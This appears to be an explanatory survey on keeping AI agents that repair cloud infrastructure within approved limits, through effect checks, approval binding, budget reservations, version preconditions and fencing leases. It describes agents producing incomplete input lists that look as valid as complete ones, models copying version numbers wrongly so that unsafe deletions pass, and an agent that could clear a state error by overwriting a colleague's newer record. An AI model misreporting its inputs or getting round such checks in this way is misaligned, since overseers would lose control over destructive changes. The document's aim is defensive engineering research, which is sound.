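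Zhang and colleagues worked out the approved results for three public database tasks in advance, then made some runs go wrong through a hidden extra write, a missing row or an altered value. A checker that examined only the submitted commands let all 27 faulty runs through, while EffectMatch stopped them all and completed the nine clean runs. On 12 business tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results, whereas a system that cancelled changes only after an error message accepted them all. A larger test on 206 tasks went equally well, but it used the saved outcome of a correct run as the approved result, which a company facing a new fault would not have.

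EffectMatch is hard to apply to cloud repairs, partly because it can stop a bad result only if the target can hold changes back for inspection. Databases can do this, but many remote services cannot, such as an API that deletes a volume immediately. For those services, Zhang and colleagues restrict the request beforehand and compare the result afterwards, which can halt later steps but not undo the damage.

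Somebody also has to list the permitted changes. This is easy for an invoice but harder for a service restart, because a service may legitimately alter many records as it starts up. The agent can't write the list itself, since it would then be approving its own work.

### An approved file that depends on other files

Pipeline approvals often apply to a file. A system can detect later edits to that file by storing its digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do. Hossen (2026) points out in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* that the approved file may depend on many others. Suppose a reviewer approves deploy.yml, a pipeline file that runs Terraform's apply step. Terraform reads a directory of other files, one of which sets the deployed software's permissions. If someone edits that permissions file after the approval, the digest of deploy.yml stays the same, so the check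 passes and the run creates permissions that nobody reviewed.

Such edits are common in ordinary work. Hossen examined 5,251 commits (saved sets of changes) in 20 public repositories and found 542 that changed a file the approved run would read. In 296 of these (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same. The share for a typical project is uncertain because three repositories account for 203 of the 296. Hossen's 95% interval for it runs from 35.6% to 70.6%.

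Hossen tested such edits on local copies of two of the repositories. One edit gave the deployed software permission to write to a storage bucket that it could previously only read. The other changed a single line to lower the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both.

The simplest remedy is to approve one commit, which is a snapshot of the whole repository, and run exactly that. Terraform users can similarly save the output of the plan step and have the apply step carry out exactly those operations. Neither approach suits an approval that has to last, such as permission for an agent to run the deployment command for several weeks, because any later edit would end it. For lasting approvals, Hossen proposes tying the approval to every file that the run is set up to read. In the repositories studied, someone would have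 had to renew such an approval after about one commit in ten.

The agent is an unreliable source for that list of files. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce the record for four cases and got 62 usable results. The agents calculated the digest correctly in 61 of them, and 59 covered every required file. But on one Terraform deployment, 16 runs produced five different file selections, and two of those runs left out all 42 Terraform files. Those two records looked as valid as the others, so a program checking them would have had no basis for rejecting them.

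The agents ran on GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned off, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may choose more consistently, but a checker still could not tell a complete selection from an incomplete one from the record. Hossen recommends taking the list from a source the checker can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs, and treating the agent's list as a suggestion.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, applies the same idea to test results and other evidence. A test result or approval counts only for the exact software version and policy it was produced under, and the system checks the version and policy again immediately before a merge or deployment. For example, a passing test on yesterday's commit would not justify deploying today's. Koch provides a design and reference code, but no results from production.

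### Approvals that draw on a shared budget

Two approvals that are each valid alone can together exceed a limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to spend one more. Both requests reach the policy check before either payment goes through, so both pass and the team spends 11. Because the payments come from different accounts, a system that checks only for conflicting writes will not detect the problem.

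The same can happen with a limit on repairs. Suppose an operations agent may delete at most five volumes and has deleted four. Two helpers could each read the count of four, conclude that one more deletion is allowed, and delete one volume, bringing the total to six.

Human review leaves more time for this to go wrong. If a manager takes an hour to review a request made at 9 credits, another agent may spend the last credit before the manager decides. The system can check the budget again when the manager approves, which prevents overspending, but the approval may come too late to use. Or it can reserve the credit as soon as the request goes to review, so nobody else can spend it.

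Peng and Wu built a prototype called MasuGate that supports both methods, and tested them with approvals that took one second while other requests competed for the same budgets. With rechecking, the conditions for every pending approval no longer held by the time it arrived, which never happened with reservations. However, reservations slowed other work in the most crowded test, which had 64 teams. During the wait, 12.4% of unrelated requests finished, compared with 18.0% under rechecking.

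In another test, 256 requests competed for a budget that covered 50 payments. MasuGate allowed exactly 50. Cedar, an existing policy engine, allowed about 81 on average. It applied its rules correctly to the figures it received, but each request carried a spending total that was out of date by the time the payment went through.

A governance tool can enforce one limit but miss changes to others. In a simulated purchasing process, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit kept every user within a daily cost limit, for which it has a built-in counter. But on average, 12.6 of the 71.6 purchases it completed per run relied on a team budget or stock level that had since changed. The tests used no language model. Peng and Wu also deliberately made conflicts frequent, so the rates would be lower where agents seldom share a budget.

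Earlier actions can use up money or stock, and they can also remove the need for the approved action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt at the same action may already have succeeded. An agent that orders a server and loses its connection before the reply arrives might order another under the same valid approval.

### What the checks assume

These protections work only if every write passes through the check. Peng and Wu exclude direct database edits and administrators' scripts from MasuGate's guarantee unless those edits and scripts follow the same rules. A stray token like the one PocketOS's agent found would let an agent avoid an approval check.

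The policy also has to include every fact that matters. If the policy for deleting volumes requires an approval but doesn't require that the volume be unused, the check will pass even when a colleague's database is on V-17. Santos-Grueiro's proofs take the policy as given, so they can't show that something is missing from it.

CommitGate relies on the people and systems that issue approvals and report facts to be honest and accurate. Santos-Grueiro set the component that looks up current facts to report outdated ones as current, and CommitGate's first check still passed in all three test systems.

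Cloud repairs also make it hard to check the approval and write the change in one step, because the provider that deletes a volume has no access to the company's approval system. The approval system could issue a short-lived permit for one deletion, but the permit may stay usable after an engineer withdraws the approval. If it lasted a minute, an engineer who withdrew the approval 30 seconds before 10:20 could still lose volume V-17.

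## What if the target changes before the agent writes?

An approved, narrowly scoped repair can still do harm if its target has changed since the agent inspected it (target drift). The most reliable protection is a state precondition, a condition on the target's current state that the target itself checks in the same step as the write.

Suppose the approval to delete V-17 still stands, but at 10:10 a test job attaches the volume and starts saving results to it. The volume's record moves from version 12 to version 13 and now lists the volume as in use. At 10:20 the agent's delete command arrives with no condition attached, so the provider deletes the volume and the results on it. The agent could have prevented this by adding either a version check ("delete V-17 only if it is still at version 12") or a condition on the fact that made the deletion safe ("delete V-17 only if nothing is using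 it").

The two conditions give different results in other cases. If a colleague had only edited V-17's billing label at 10:10, the version check would have blocked a deletion that was still safe. If the job had finished and released the volume by 10:18, the condition on use would have let the agent delete a volume full of new results, while the version check would have prevented it. Some clouds, including AWS, already block the deletion of a volume while a machine is using it, but this rule would also have allowed the deletion once the job had finished.

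### Where drift comes from

Much drift comes from engineers changing resources by hand as part of their work. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, interviewed a major cloud provider about why engineers do this instead of using infrastructure as code. During an incident, a single API call is faster than editing a file and deploying it. Engineers tuning performance want to try many settings quickly, and those debugging a live system temporarily turn on extra logging. Agents that repair faults are especially likely to run into such changes, because they work on the same incidents.

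If nobody copies a manual change into the files, the live resources no longer match their declaration, which is called infrastructure drift. The next Terraform run treats the files as correct and reverses the change, so an emergency fix may disappear days later. Automatic scaling and software updates also cause drift. The files and the live system can even differ from the start. Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) point out in *RIVA* that a bug in a provisioning tool can make it create a resource with missing settings and report no error.

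Cloud systems keep several copies of their records, so an agent can also act on an old state by reading a copy that has not yet been updated. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) groups this with the lost reply that leads an agent to repeat a finished action. In both cases, the state the agent sees differs from the actual state when its command runs.

Abuzakuk and colleagues tested a more severe case by making one of AIOpsLab's monitoring tools return empty text instead of logs or metrics, with no error message. A standard agent's success rate fell from 22.2% to 11.1% at locating faults and from 50% to 40% at detecting them. The researchers' own system, RIVA, must check each property with two different tools before reaching a conclusion. With a broken tool, it averaged 50.0% across all tasks, compared with 27.3% for the standard agent. These averages are hard to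 interpret, because RIVA scored lower (43.8%) when every tool worked. Cross-checking also can't help if both tools read the same outdated record.

### Two automations that undo each other

Perez (2024), in *Automated Cloud Remediation*, describes a client whose security group (a set of AWS firewall rules) allowed traffic from any IPv4 address. A security tool removed the rule. CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, then detected that the live settings no longer matched its template and restored the rule. The two tools repeated this for an entire weekend before anyone noticed.

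Perez's company sells cloud remediation, and the article does not name the client. The article says CloudFormation's drift detection restored the rule, but that feature is designed to report differences, so other automation may have been responsible. Such a reversal is plausible, because a Kubernetes controller or a scheduled Terraform run would also undo a direct fix.

A state precondition would not have ended this loop, because each tool read the current settings before changing them and neither acted on outdated information. The tools enforced different rules, so the loop could end only when someone changed the template or switched off one of the tools.

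NSync, the system that Yang, Guan and colleagues built, automates the first of these remedies for Terraform by copying live changes back into the files. AWS can log API calls in a service called CloudTrail, so the log includes manual changes as well as Terraform's. NSync works in three stages:

1. It reads the log, discards calls that only read data, and labels the rest as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching a resource.
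2. It cancels out temporary changes, such as a machine that someone created and later deleted.
3. It edits the Terraform files and compares them with the live system through read-only tools, so it never has to apply an edit to find out whether it is right.

The researchers tested NSync on 372 drift scenarios in five public Terraform projects, the largest with 1,930 resources. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it produced a correct edit on a single attempt 80% of the time, compared with 49% for a general-purpose agent using the same model. Given three attempts, NSync got at least one right in 97% of scenarios and the general agent in 71%. The single-attempt figure matters more for unattended use, because an agent with three edits still has to identify the correct one. Newer models would probably do better. The scenarios may be tidier than real manual edits, since the researchers created the drift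 by deploying altered Terraform files.

The general agent often failed because it relied on Terraform's plan, which would reverse manual changes. The agent sometimes concluded that applying the plan would fix the drift. In production, that mistake would undo an engineer's emergency repair.

NSync's main weakness is that it treats every live change as one that should stay. It would make permanent an engineer's manual closure of a dangerous firewall rule, but if someone opened the firewall by mistake, it would also write that mistake into the code, and later deployments would enforce it. Yang and colleagues leave distinguishing these cases to future work.

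### The wrong target from the start

Sometimes nothing has changed and the agent has simply addressed the wrong environment, as in the PocketOS and Prisma incidents.

A version check does not stop an agent from deleting a resource in the wrong environment. If an agent mistakes a production volume for a staging one, reads its version and sends that version back with the delete command, the versions match. The condition on the command has to identify the intended environment, for example by allowing the deletion only if the volume is labeled "staging". The expected label must come from the task, because an agent that copies it from the resource it has just read will always find a match.

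A fault in the software that runs the language model can also redirect an agent. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* describes a test on software that runs one model for several customers and saves time by storing intermediate results for text their requests share. When the researchers interrupted the loading of one customer's results, the software treated the incomplete data as ready. In all ten runs, the model then answered a second customer's request with a correctly formatted tool call that named the first customer.

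The researchers recorded these calls but did not execute them. A service that takes the customer's identity from the login instead of the call would reject such a request.

### Conditions that existing systems can test

The If-Match header in HTTP, the protocol that cloud APIs use, solved much of this problem before agents existed. Akamai's *Concurrency control* explains how the header works in that company's API. The server returns a tag with each resource a program reads, and the program can send that tag back in the header when it updates the resource. The server accepts the update only if the resource still matches the tag, and otherwise returns error 412. The header is optional, so a program that omits it overwrites whatever is there.

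Kubernetes gives every object a resourceVersion, which changes whenever the object does. If an update includes a resourceVersion that differs from the stored one, Kubernetes rejects it with a conflict error, according to support.tools' *kubernetes apply client side vs server side*. Databases allow broader conditions. A program can tell a database to mark a file as deleted only if its version is 12, or only if nothing references it, and the database checks the condition as part of the write. Amazon's DynamoDB does this with "condition expressions".

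Agent software doesn't always use these features. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* reports a live run in which two coding sessions had approval to write to the same file. One session wrote to the file, and the other then overwrote those new contents. The software had checked the approval, the path and the operation, but not the file's current version. In a separate controlled test, the software with a version check added blocked all 160 conflicting writes.

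Terraform has its own check for saved plans. It records the resources it manages in a file called the state. Each new snapshot of the state has a higher serial number, and an identifier called the lineage distinguishes one state from another. According to a HashiCorp forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a saved plan contains both values. When someone applies the plan, Terraform compares them with the latest snapshot and refuses to continue unless both match. The lineage check should also catch an attempt to apply a staging plan to production, provided that the two environments have separate states.

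This check covers only Terraform's record of the cloud. Suppose Terraform saves a plan at 10:00 to delete volume V-17, and a job attaches the volume through the API at 10:10. Terraform's record has not changed, so the serial still matches and the plan passes the check. A user in the same thread found that even Terraform's apply step left the serial unchanged when there was nothing to alter.

Running a new plan just before the apply step helps because Terraform rereads the live resources, but a reviewer may not see every change Terraform finds. According to IBM, which owns HashiCorp, newer versions report an outside change only if it relates directly to something the plan would modify. Versions 0.15.4 to 1.1 reported every change they detected.

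### Why a separate check leaves a gap

Like rereading an approval, rereading the target just before an ordinary write shortens the gap between check and use but does not close it.

The Sovereign Execution Broker, the credential-holding program by He and Yu, works this way. Before each change, it queries the live system and allows the change only if

Distance(Project(E), Project(S)) ≤ ε.

Here E is the state the approval relied on and S is the current state. Project selects the facts relevant to the change, Distance measures how much those facts have changed, and ε is the tolerance the company's policy sets. In 1,000 tests with a deliberately altered network setting, the broker refused every request.

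With the tolerance at zero, the broker also refused every request whose target had changed at all, even if somebody had only edited a description or a tag. It refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload for this reason. He and Yu do not report results for a looser tolerance, which would have to distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones.

On AWS, the query typically took 85 milliseconds, and the broker then needed another 47 to obtain its credential before it could write. The check would miss any change made after the query. The query may also return outdated information, as He and Yu acknowledge.

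The risk from a short gap depends on how often the target changes. If changes come at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one during a gap of length t is 1 − e^(−λt). For a volume that changes once a day on average, this gives 1.4% for a 20-minute gap and about one in 860,000 for a gap of a tenth of a second, so rereading the target just before the write greatly reduces the risk. But the formula assumes random changes, whereas during an incident several people and programs react to the same fault, and an attacker can choose when to make a change.

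Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how often agents leave such openings. Their TOCTOU-Bench contains 66 tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office software. By their count, 56 of the tasks require an agent to read something and later act as if it had not changed. They tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of plans with an opening only from 55 to 53.
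- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans.
- Combining two risky calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the Slack tasks, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call.

With all three defences in place, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is puzzling, because Lilienthal and Hong had hand-labelled 55 of the 66 plans as vulnerable. It may count only the cases that the monitor detected. The study also measures only openings and does not report any harmful changes made during them. GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones also take time to reason between calls.

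### Which changes should stop a repair?

A version number shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit. The refund is still allowed if the limit falls to £90 but not if it falls to £50, yet both changes raise the version number of the record that holds the limit.

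Lyu and colleagues' system, ATR, stores the conditions that justify an action and rechecks only those that a change could affect. For a cloud repair, the conditions might be that the incident is still open, nobody else has fixed it, the agent may restart the service and no maintenance freeze is in force. ATR then keeps the action, refreshes minor details, sends the agent back to replan or blocks the action. In 210,000 runs of 15 scripted cases, ATR made the intended decision every time. A simple rule that replanned after any version change also prevented every invalid action, but it needlessly replanned all 84,000 that were still valid. The researchers wrote the conditions themselves and did not run a language model, so the test shows that the mechanism works when someone has supplied the right conditions.

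Zheng and colleagues compared such checks in the most detail. Their test system, ShiftGuard, covers sixteen operations on jobs, data pipelines, storage and access rights, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting a role. For each operation, they listed the conditions that make it safe. They then paired harmful changes with harmless ones and made each change just before the write.

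One operation promotes a data snapshot (puts it into use). The agent sees that the snapshot is at version 17 and has passed validation. The table shows how three checks respond to three changes that happen after the agent reads this information.

| Change before the write | Global counter | Version check | Safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now fails (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
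| An audit number changes (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program writes a monitoring note elsewhere (still version 17) | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The global counter rises after a change anywhere in the system. The version check covers only the snapshot's own record. The last check tests the conditions themselves, for example that the snapshot has passed validation and that nobody has already promoted it.

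Zheng and colleagues ran all sixteen operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They tested each protection method on 3,520 scripted decisions, of which 1,600 involved a harmful change, 1,600 a harmless one and 320 no change.

| Protection | Unsafe writes | Needless blocks | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
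| Global counter | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Safety conditions in the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |
| Permission checked in another system | 9.1% | 0% | 74.4% |

The percentages are shares of all decisions. The global counter blocked 100% of the harmless changes, and the version check blocked 80%. Safe completions include cases where the other writer had already produced the right result. Most of the decisions not shown in a row are correct refusals.

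The separate check did no better than no check, because the researchers made every change happen between the check and the write. The permission check in another system failed similarly when someone revoked the permission between the check and the write.

In a serializable transaction, the database detects conflicts between overlapping operations and makes one of them retry. This was as safe as checking the conditions in the write itself, but took a median of 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19. The difference would be negligible for an agent that takes seconds to reason.

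A row lock makes other writers wait until the agent has finished, which partly explains its high completion rate. In the snapshot example, the agent could promote the snapshot while another writer, trying to record that validation had failed, was waiting for the lock. The promotion would count as safe because the failure was not yet recorded, but users would still get a bad snapshot.

The researchers also ran a version in which changes arrived at random while the agent paused to think for a fraction of a second. With sixteen other writers, a pause of 0.3 seconds and mostly harmful changes, unprotected writes were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. With the separate check, the unsafe rate never exceeded 0.2% in these runs, so its result in the table is a worst case. But the gap between check and write was very short in that database, and a cloud query followed by a credential request leaves a longer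 one.

A version check blocks more attempts needlessly when more of the changes are harmless. In the same busy setting, it needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of changes were harmless and 45.5% when 70% were. At 70%, testing the safety conditions led to safe completion in 77.8% of attempts, compared with 33.5% for the version check and 3.5% for the global counter. Zheng and colleagues chose these shares of harmless changes, and neither they nor Lyu and colleagues measured how often changes in a real cloud are harmless.

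The perfect safety score for the conditions is less impressive than it looks, because the same team wrote the conditions, the harmful changes and the program that judged the results. Each harmful change also broke a condition that the guard tested.

### Where the version number comes from

A version check can fail if the model supplies the version number. Suppose volume V-17 is at version 12, but the model mistakenly writes 13 in its delete command. If the volume's record doesn't change, the provider rejects the command. But if a job attaches the volume at 10:10, the record moves to version 13, the numbers match, and the provider deletes a volume in use.

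Zheng and colleagues found this error when they replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open models. When the version number came from the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. None did when the surrounding program recorded the number as it fetched the data for the model.

The rate varied widely between models. Phi-4-mini wrote a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers tested separately, had a similar rate of 14.8%, which rose to 31.7% when they collected its proposals again. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the number correctly and stayed at or below 1.1%. The researchers didn't test any leading commercial models, and a stronger model would probably copy the number more reliably. Still, recording the number in the program takes almost no effort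 and removes the risk.

An agent may also have a reason to change the serial number. Terraform's hosted services refuse to store a new state record unless its serial is higher than that of the record they hold. HashiCorp's *Error uploading state* recommends uploading the record again with a higher serial. This is reasonable once an engineer has confirmed that the record is right, but an agent that skipped this check could clear the error by replacing a colleague's newer record with an old one.

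The models' stated confidence could not replace a check, because a model can't detect a change that happens after its last reading. Across the main set, 87% of proposals fell in the top tenth of the confidence scale, and confidence distinguished safe from unsafe actions little better than chance.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Safety conditions, like approval policies, can leave out something that matters. Zheng and colleagues tested five further hazards that their conditions did not cover:

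- A job starts using a file that the agent is about to delete.
- An approval expires before the agent grants the role.
- Somebody promotes a newer snapshot first.
- Another replacement of the same credential is already under way.
- The spare capacity runs out before the agent scales up a job.

All five hazards got past the safety conditions in all 20 trials. This was certain to happen because the researchers had chosen hazards outside the conditions, but it shows how an incomplete list of conditions lets hazards through. The version check stopped the three hazards that changed the target's own record. It missed the new use of the file and the lack of capacity because the database stored those facts in other tables. The global counter also missed them because it did not track those tables.

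Errors in the conditions had similar effects. When the researchers removed the permission check, 8.0% of the replayed decisions led to an unsafe write. When the guard tested the right conditions on the wrong resource of the same type, up to 15.1% of a model's decisions led to one. For V-17, that would mean checking that V-71 is unused and then deleting V-17.

Which kind of check to use therefore depends on the operation. Before an irreversible deletion, a company might require both an unchanged version and the safety conditions, since after a needless refusal the agent only has to read the target again and perhaps get another approval. The same rule might prevent an agent from ever restarting a failing job whose record updates every few seconds.

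For the file deletion, Zheng and colleagues also tried to add the missing condition by making the delete command check that no other record refers to the file. This worked when the new reference was in the database before the deletion began. When the two operations overlapped, in all 100 trials the agent deleted a file that was in use, because the command was working from a snapshot of the data that predated the new reference.

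Requiring both the program that adds references and the program that deletes files to lock the file's record first solved the problem. When the two overlapped, the deleting program waited for the other to finish, then checked for references in a new command, found one and stopped. There were no unsafe deletions in 100 trials, and the median time for an ordinary deletion rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The fix works only if every program that adds references takes the same lock.

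Facts in separate systems are harder to protect, because no single database can lock them all. In a test by Lyu and colleagues, the refund limit changed after the final check but before the payment. When the payment system checked only the order, the refund went through in all 100 repetitions. When it also checked the version of the limit, it rejected the refund every time. A cloud provider normally can't make this kind of check for a company's maintenance freeze or approvals.

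### How the wording of a refusal affects the agent

An agent whose write fails may try again. Zheng and colleagues took 1,839 cases in which a harmful change had led to a refusal and gave four small models different explanations of the refusal. Retrying was unsafe in every case. The table shows how often the models retried, both for all four combined and for the two that differed most after the plainest notice that included current data.

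| Notice to the agent | All models | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% | 96.5% | 26.9% |
| The version changed, with the current data | 26.6% | 86.7% | 1.2% |
| A precondition failed, with the current data | 5.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0.0% |

Providing current data helped, and so did explaining why the write was rejected. An error that reports only a changed version may lead the model to try a newer version number, whereas a failed precondition suggests that the action itself is no longer right. Naming the exact condition reduced retries by a further 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

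The guard stayed on throughout, so the wording of the notices affected only how often it had to refuse again. Because every retry was unsafe, a model that gave up after any refusal would have scored perfectly. The test does not show whether the clearer notices would also discourage a sensible retry, such as deleting V-17 after a colleague has changed only its billing label.

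## How do leases and fences stop an agent that has lost its turn?

A company that runs several repair agents needs to give each repair to one agent at a time, usually through a lease, which is exclusive permission to act on a resource for a set time. If the agent holding the lease stops responding, another agent can take over once the lease expires. But the first agent may only have been slow, and the lease does not stop it from resuming and sending an old command. A fence blocks that command by checking requests at the target and rejecting any with an ownership number older than the newest one issued.

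Suppose the failing test jobs set off two alarms, each of which starts an agent. Without coordination, agent A might delete V-17 while agent B is copying data onto it. An ordinary lock would let only one agent work on the volume until it released the lock. But if that agent crashed first, the lock would block the repair until somebody removed it. A lease avoids this because it expires even if nobody releases it.

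### What a lease promises

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for file servers whose clients keep local copies of files. While a client held a lease on a file, the server let no one change the file without that client's approval, so the client could safely use its copy. If the client crashed or lost its connection, the server waited for the lease to expire and then allowed the change.

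The client and server must not disagree about when the lease ends, even though their clocks may differ and the message granting the lease takes time to arrive. The client therefore has to stop early. If the server grants a lease of length tₛ, the client can rely on it only for

t꜀ = max(0, tₛ − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε).

Here m_prop is the message's travel time, m_proc is the time each side takes to process it, and ε is an allowance for clock error. With a ten-minute lease, one second for the message's travel and processing, and two seconds for clock error, the client must stop after 597 seconds.

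A shorter lease reduces the wait after a crash, but the holder has to renew it more often. For the file system that Gray and Cheriton studied, a ten-second lease removed about 90% of the traffic needed to keep unshared copies consistent, and longer leases added little. An agent that takes several minutes to diagnose a fault would have to renew a ten-second lease dozens of times, so the program around the model would have to handle the renewals.

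That program should renew the lease only while the agent is making progress, as Jarmak (2026) describes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. If it renewed automatically, an agent stuck in a loop could keep the job indefinitely.

### How a lease fails on its own

In this version of the V-17 example, a coordinating program hands out the leases.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:05 | Agent A gets a ten-minute lease on V-17, confirms that the volume is unused and prepares to delete it. |
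| 10:06 | The machine running A freezes. |
| 10:15 | A's lease expires. |
| 10:16 | Agent B gets a lease on V-17. |
| 10:18 | B finds that V-17 holds the only copy of last month's test results. It decides to keep the volume and asks for a higher storage limit instead. |
| 10:20 | A's machine recovers, and A sends its delete command. |

The cloud provider deletes V-17 because it does not check the lease, which exists only in the coordinator's records. A version check would not prevent the deletion, because B has not changed the volume. The engineer's approval is also still valid. A credential that expired with the lease would block the command, but credentials often outlast the lease. AWS's temporary role credentials, for example, last at least 15 minutes.

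Agent A could check its lease just before sending the command, but it might freeze between the check and the command. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, shows the problem with a short program that takes a lock, reads a file, changes the contents and writes them back. Even with a perfect lock service, the program can corrupt the file if it pauses too long before the write. Agents have more opportunities to pause than most programs because they wait for a model's reply at every step.

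A network delay can cause the same failure even if the agent never pauses. A command that A sends while its lease is valid may arrive after B has taken over.

### Rejecting an old number

Google dealt with such delayed requests in Chubby, a lock service that its other systems use to agree on which machine is in charge. In *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, Burrows (2006) explains that Chubby raises a lock's generation number each time the lock goes from free to held. The holder can ask for a "sequencer", a string that contains the lock's name, its type and this number. The holder attaches the sequencer to its requests, and the receiving server should reject any request whose sequencer is no longer valid. An existing file server needs only one extra parameter and one "if" statement for this check.

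Kleppmann later described the same protection using numbers called fencing tokens. As *Fencing Tokens* summarises the scheme, the lock service gives each new holder a higher number than any previous holder's. The target stores the highest number it has processed and rejects any write with a lower one. If A's lease has number 33 and B's has number 34, a target that has recorded 34 will reject A's delete command. It can do this without checking whether A crashed or comparing clocks with another machine.

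This version could fail in the V-17 case. Agent B decided to keep the volume, so it may never have sent the target a write. The highest number on record would then still be 33, and A's command would pass.

In Burrows's design, a server can check a sequencer against the most recent one it has observed or against Chubby's own records of who holds the lock. The second method would catch A's command if those records were current. The first is simpler, but B would have to register number 34 at the target as soon as it took over, before examining the volume.

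Chubby also has a fallback for servers that can't check sequencers. When a lock's holder fails, Chubby can wait up to a minute before giving the lock to anyone else, so that delayed requests have time to arrive. This delay would not have saved V-17, because A's command arrived five minutes after its lease expired.

Some uses of a lease do not need a fence. *How to do distributed locking* distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect data. If a lease fails and two agents diagnose the same fault, the company pays for some unnecessary model calls, but it may lose data if they both alter the same database. A company could therefore use leases alone to share out diagnosis and require a fence for the repair.

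### The AWS outage of October 2025

The October 2025 outage that took down Reddit and Snapchat began when a delayed program, which did not use AI, overwrote newer data with older data. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes the outage to a fault in the conventional automation of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, independently apply these plans to DynamoDB's endpoints, the names that customers' programs connect to. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last one applied.

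On the night of 19 October, the following happened:

1. One Enactor made this check and started applying its plan, but unusual delays forced it to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor applied one of the newer plans to every endpoint, then started a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. The first Enactor reached the main endpoint for the region and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
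5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which removed every network address for that endpoint.

Deleting the plan in use also prevented the Enactors from applying any other plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Customers had trouble connecting to DynamoDB in the region for almost three hours.

A fence would have rejected the write in step 4. Suppose the main endpoint had plan 240 and the delayed Enactor was trying to apply plan 210. If the DNS service had accepted a plan only when its number was higher than the current one, it would have rejected plan 210. The clean-up would then have deleted an unused plan.

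The Enactors already wrote through transactions, which kept each endpoint's update consistent when two Enactors worked at once but did not stop an older plan from replacing a newer one. Repeating the freshness check before updating each endpoint would have shortened the time between check and update but not eliminated it.

The number in this fence would show a plan's age rather than which Enactor owned the job, because AWS had designed all three Enactors to work at the same time. AWS could also have made each deletion in the clean-up conditional on the plan not being in use. It turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the fault before turning them back on, but did not describe the fix in its account.

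### When every lease expires at once

The same outage showed a drawback of leases. In EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, a management program holds a lease on each physical server. To keep a lease, the program must complete a check with the server every few minutes, and this check depends on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB failed, the checks failed too, and the leases gradually ran out over the next two and a half hours.

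Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy. But EC2 starts new ones only on servers with an active lease, so customers who asked for more got insufficient-capacity errors.

DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 AM, and the management program began renewing leases across the region. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, until the program stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the program's machines, which cleared the queues. The program renewed the last leases at 5:28, about three hours after the database recovered.

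A company that records its agents' leases in one database runs a similar risk. If the database is down for longer than a lease lasts, every agent loses its turn, and they may all request new leases as soon as it returns. This could happen during the incident they are supposed to repair. Jarmak suggests limiting how much work the system accepts, spreading retries over random intervals and reserving some capacity for recovery. Longer leases would survive a longer outage, but they would make other agents wait longer when the agent holding a lease crashes.

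### Terraform's locks and Kubernetes' leaders

Terraform and Kubernetes offer some protection against two agents acting at once, but neither fences the cloud resources themselves.

Terraform can lock its state file while it applies a change, so a second run that checks the lock has to wait or stop. The lock protects only that state. It doesn't block a direct request to the cloud's API, such as the command to delete V-17, or a Terraform run that uses a different state or has locking turned off.

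Terraform's lock normally has no time limit, so it is not a lease. If a run crashes, its lock can remain until somebody removes it with the "force-unlock" command. That command does not stop the run that held the lock. An agent might remove a lock that seems stuck and start its own run while the earlier one is only paused. When the earlier run resumes, it can keep changing resources, because the cloud has no record of the lock. Terraform's hosted services may later refuse the old run's state record because its serial number is too low, but by then the resources have changed.

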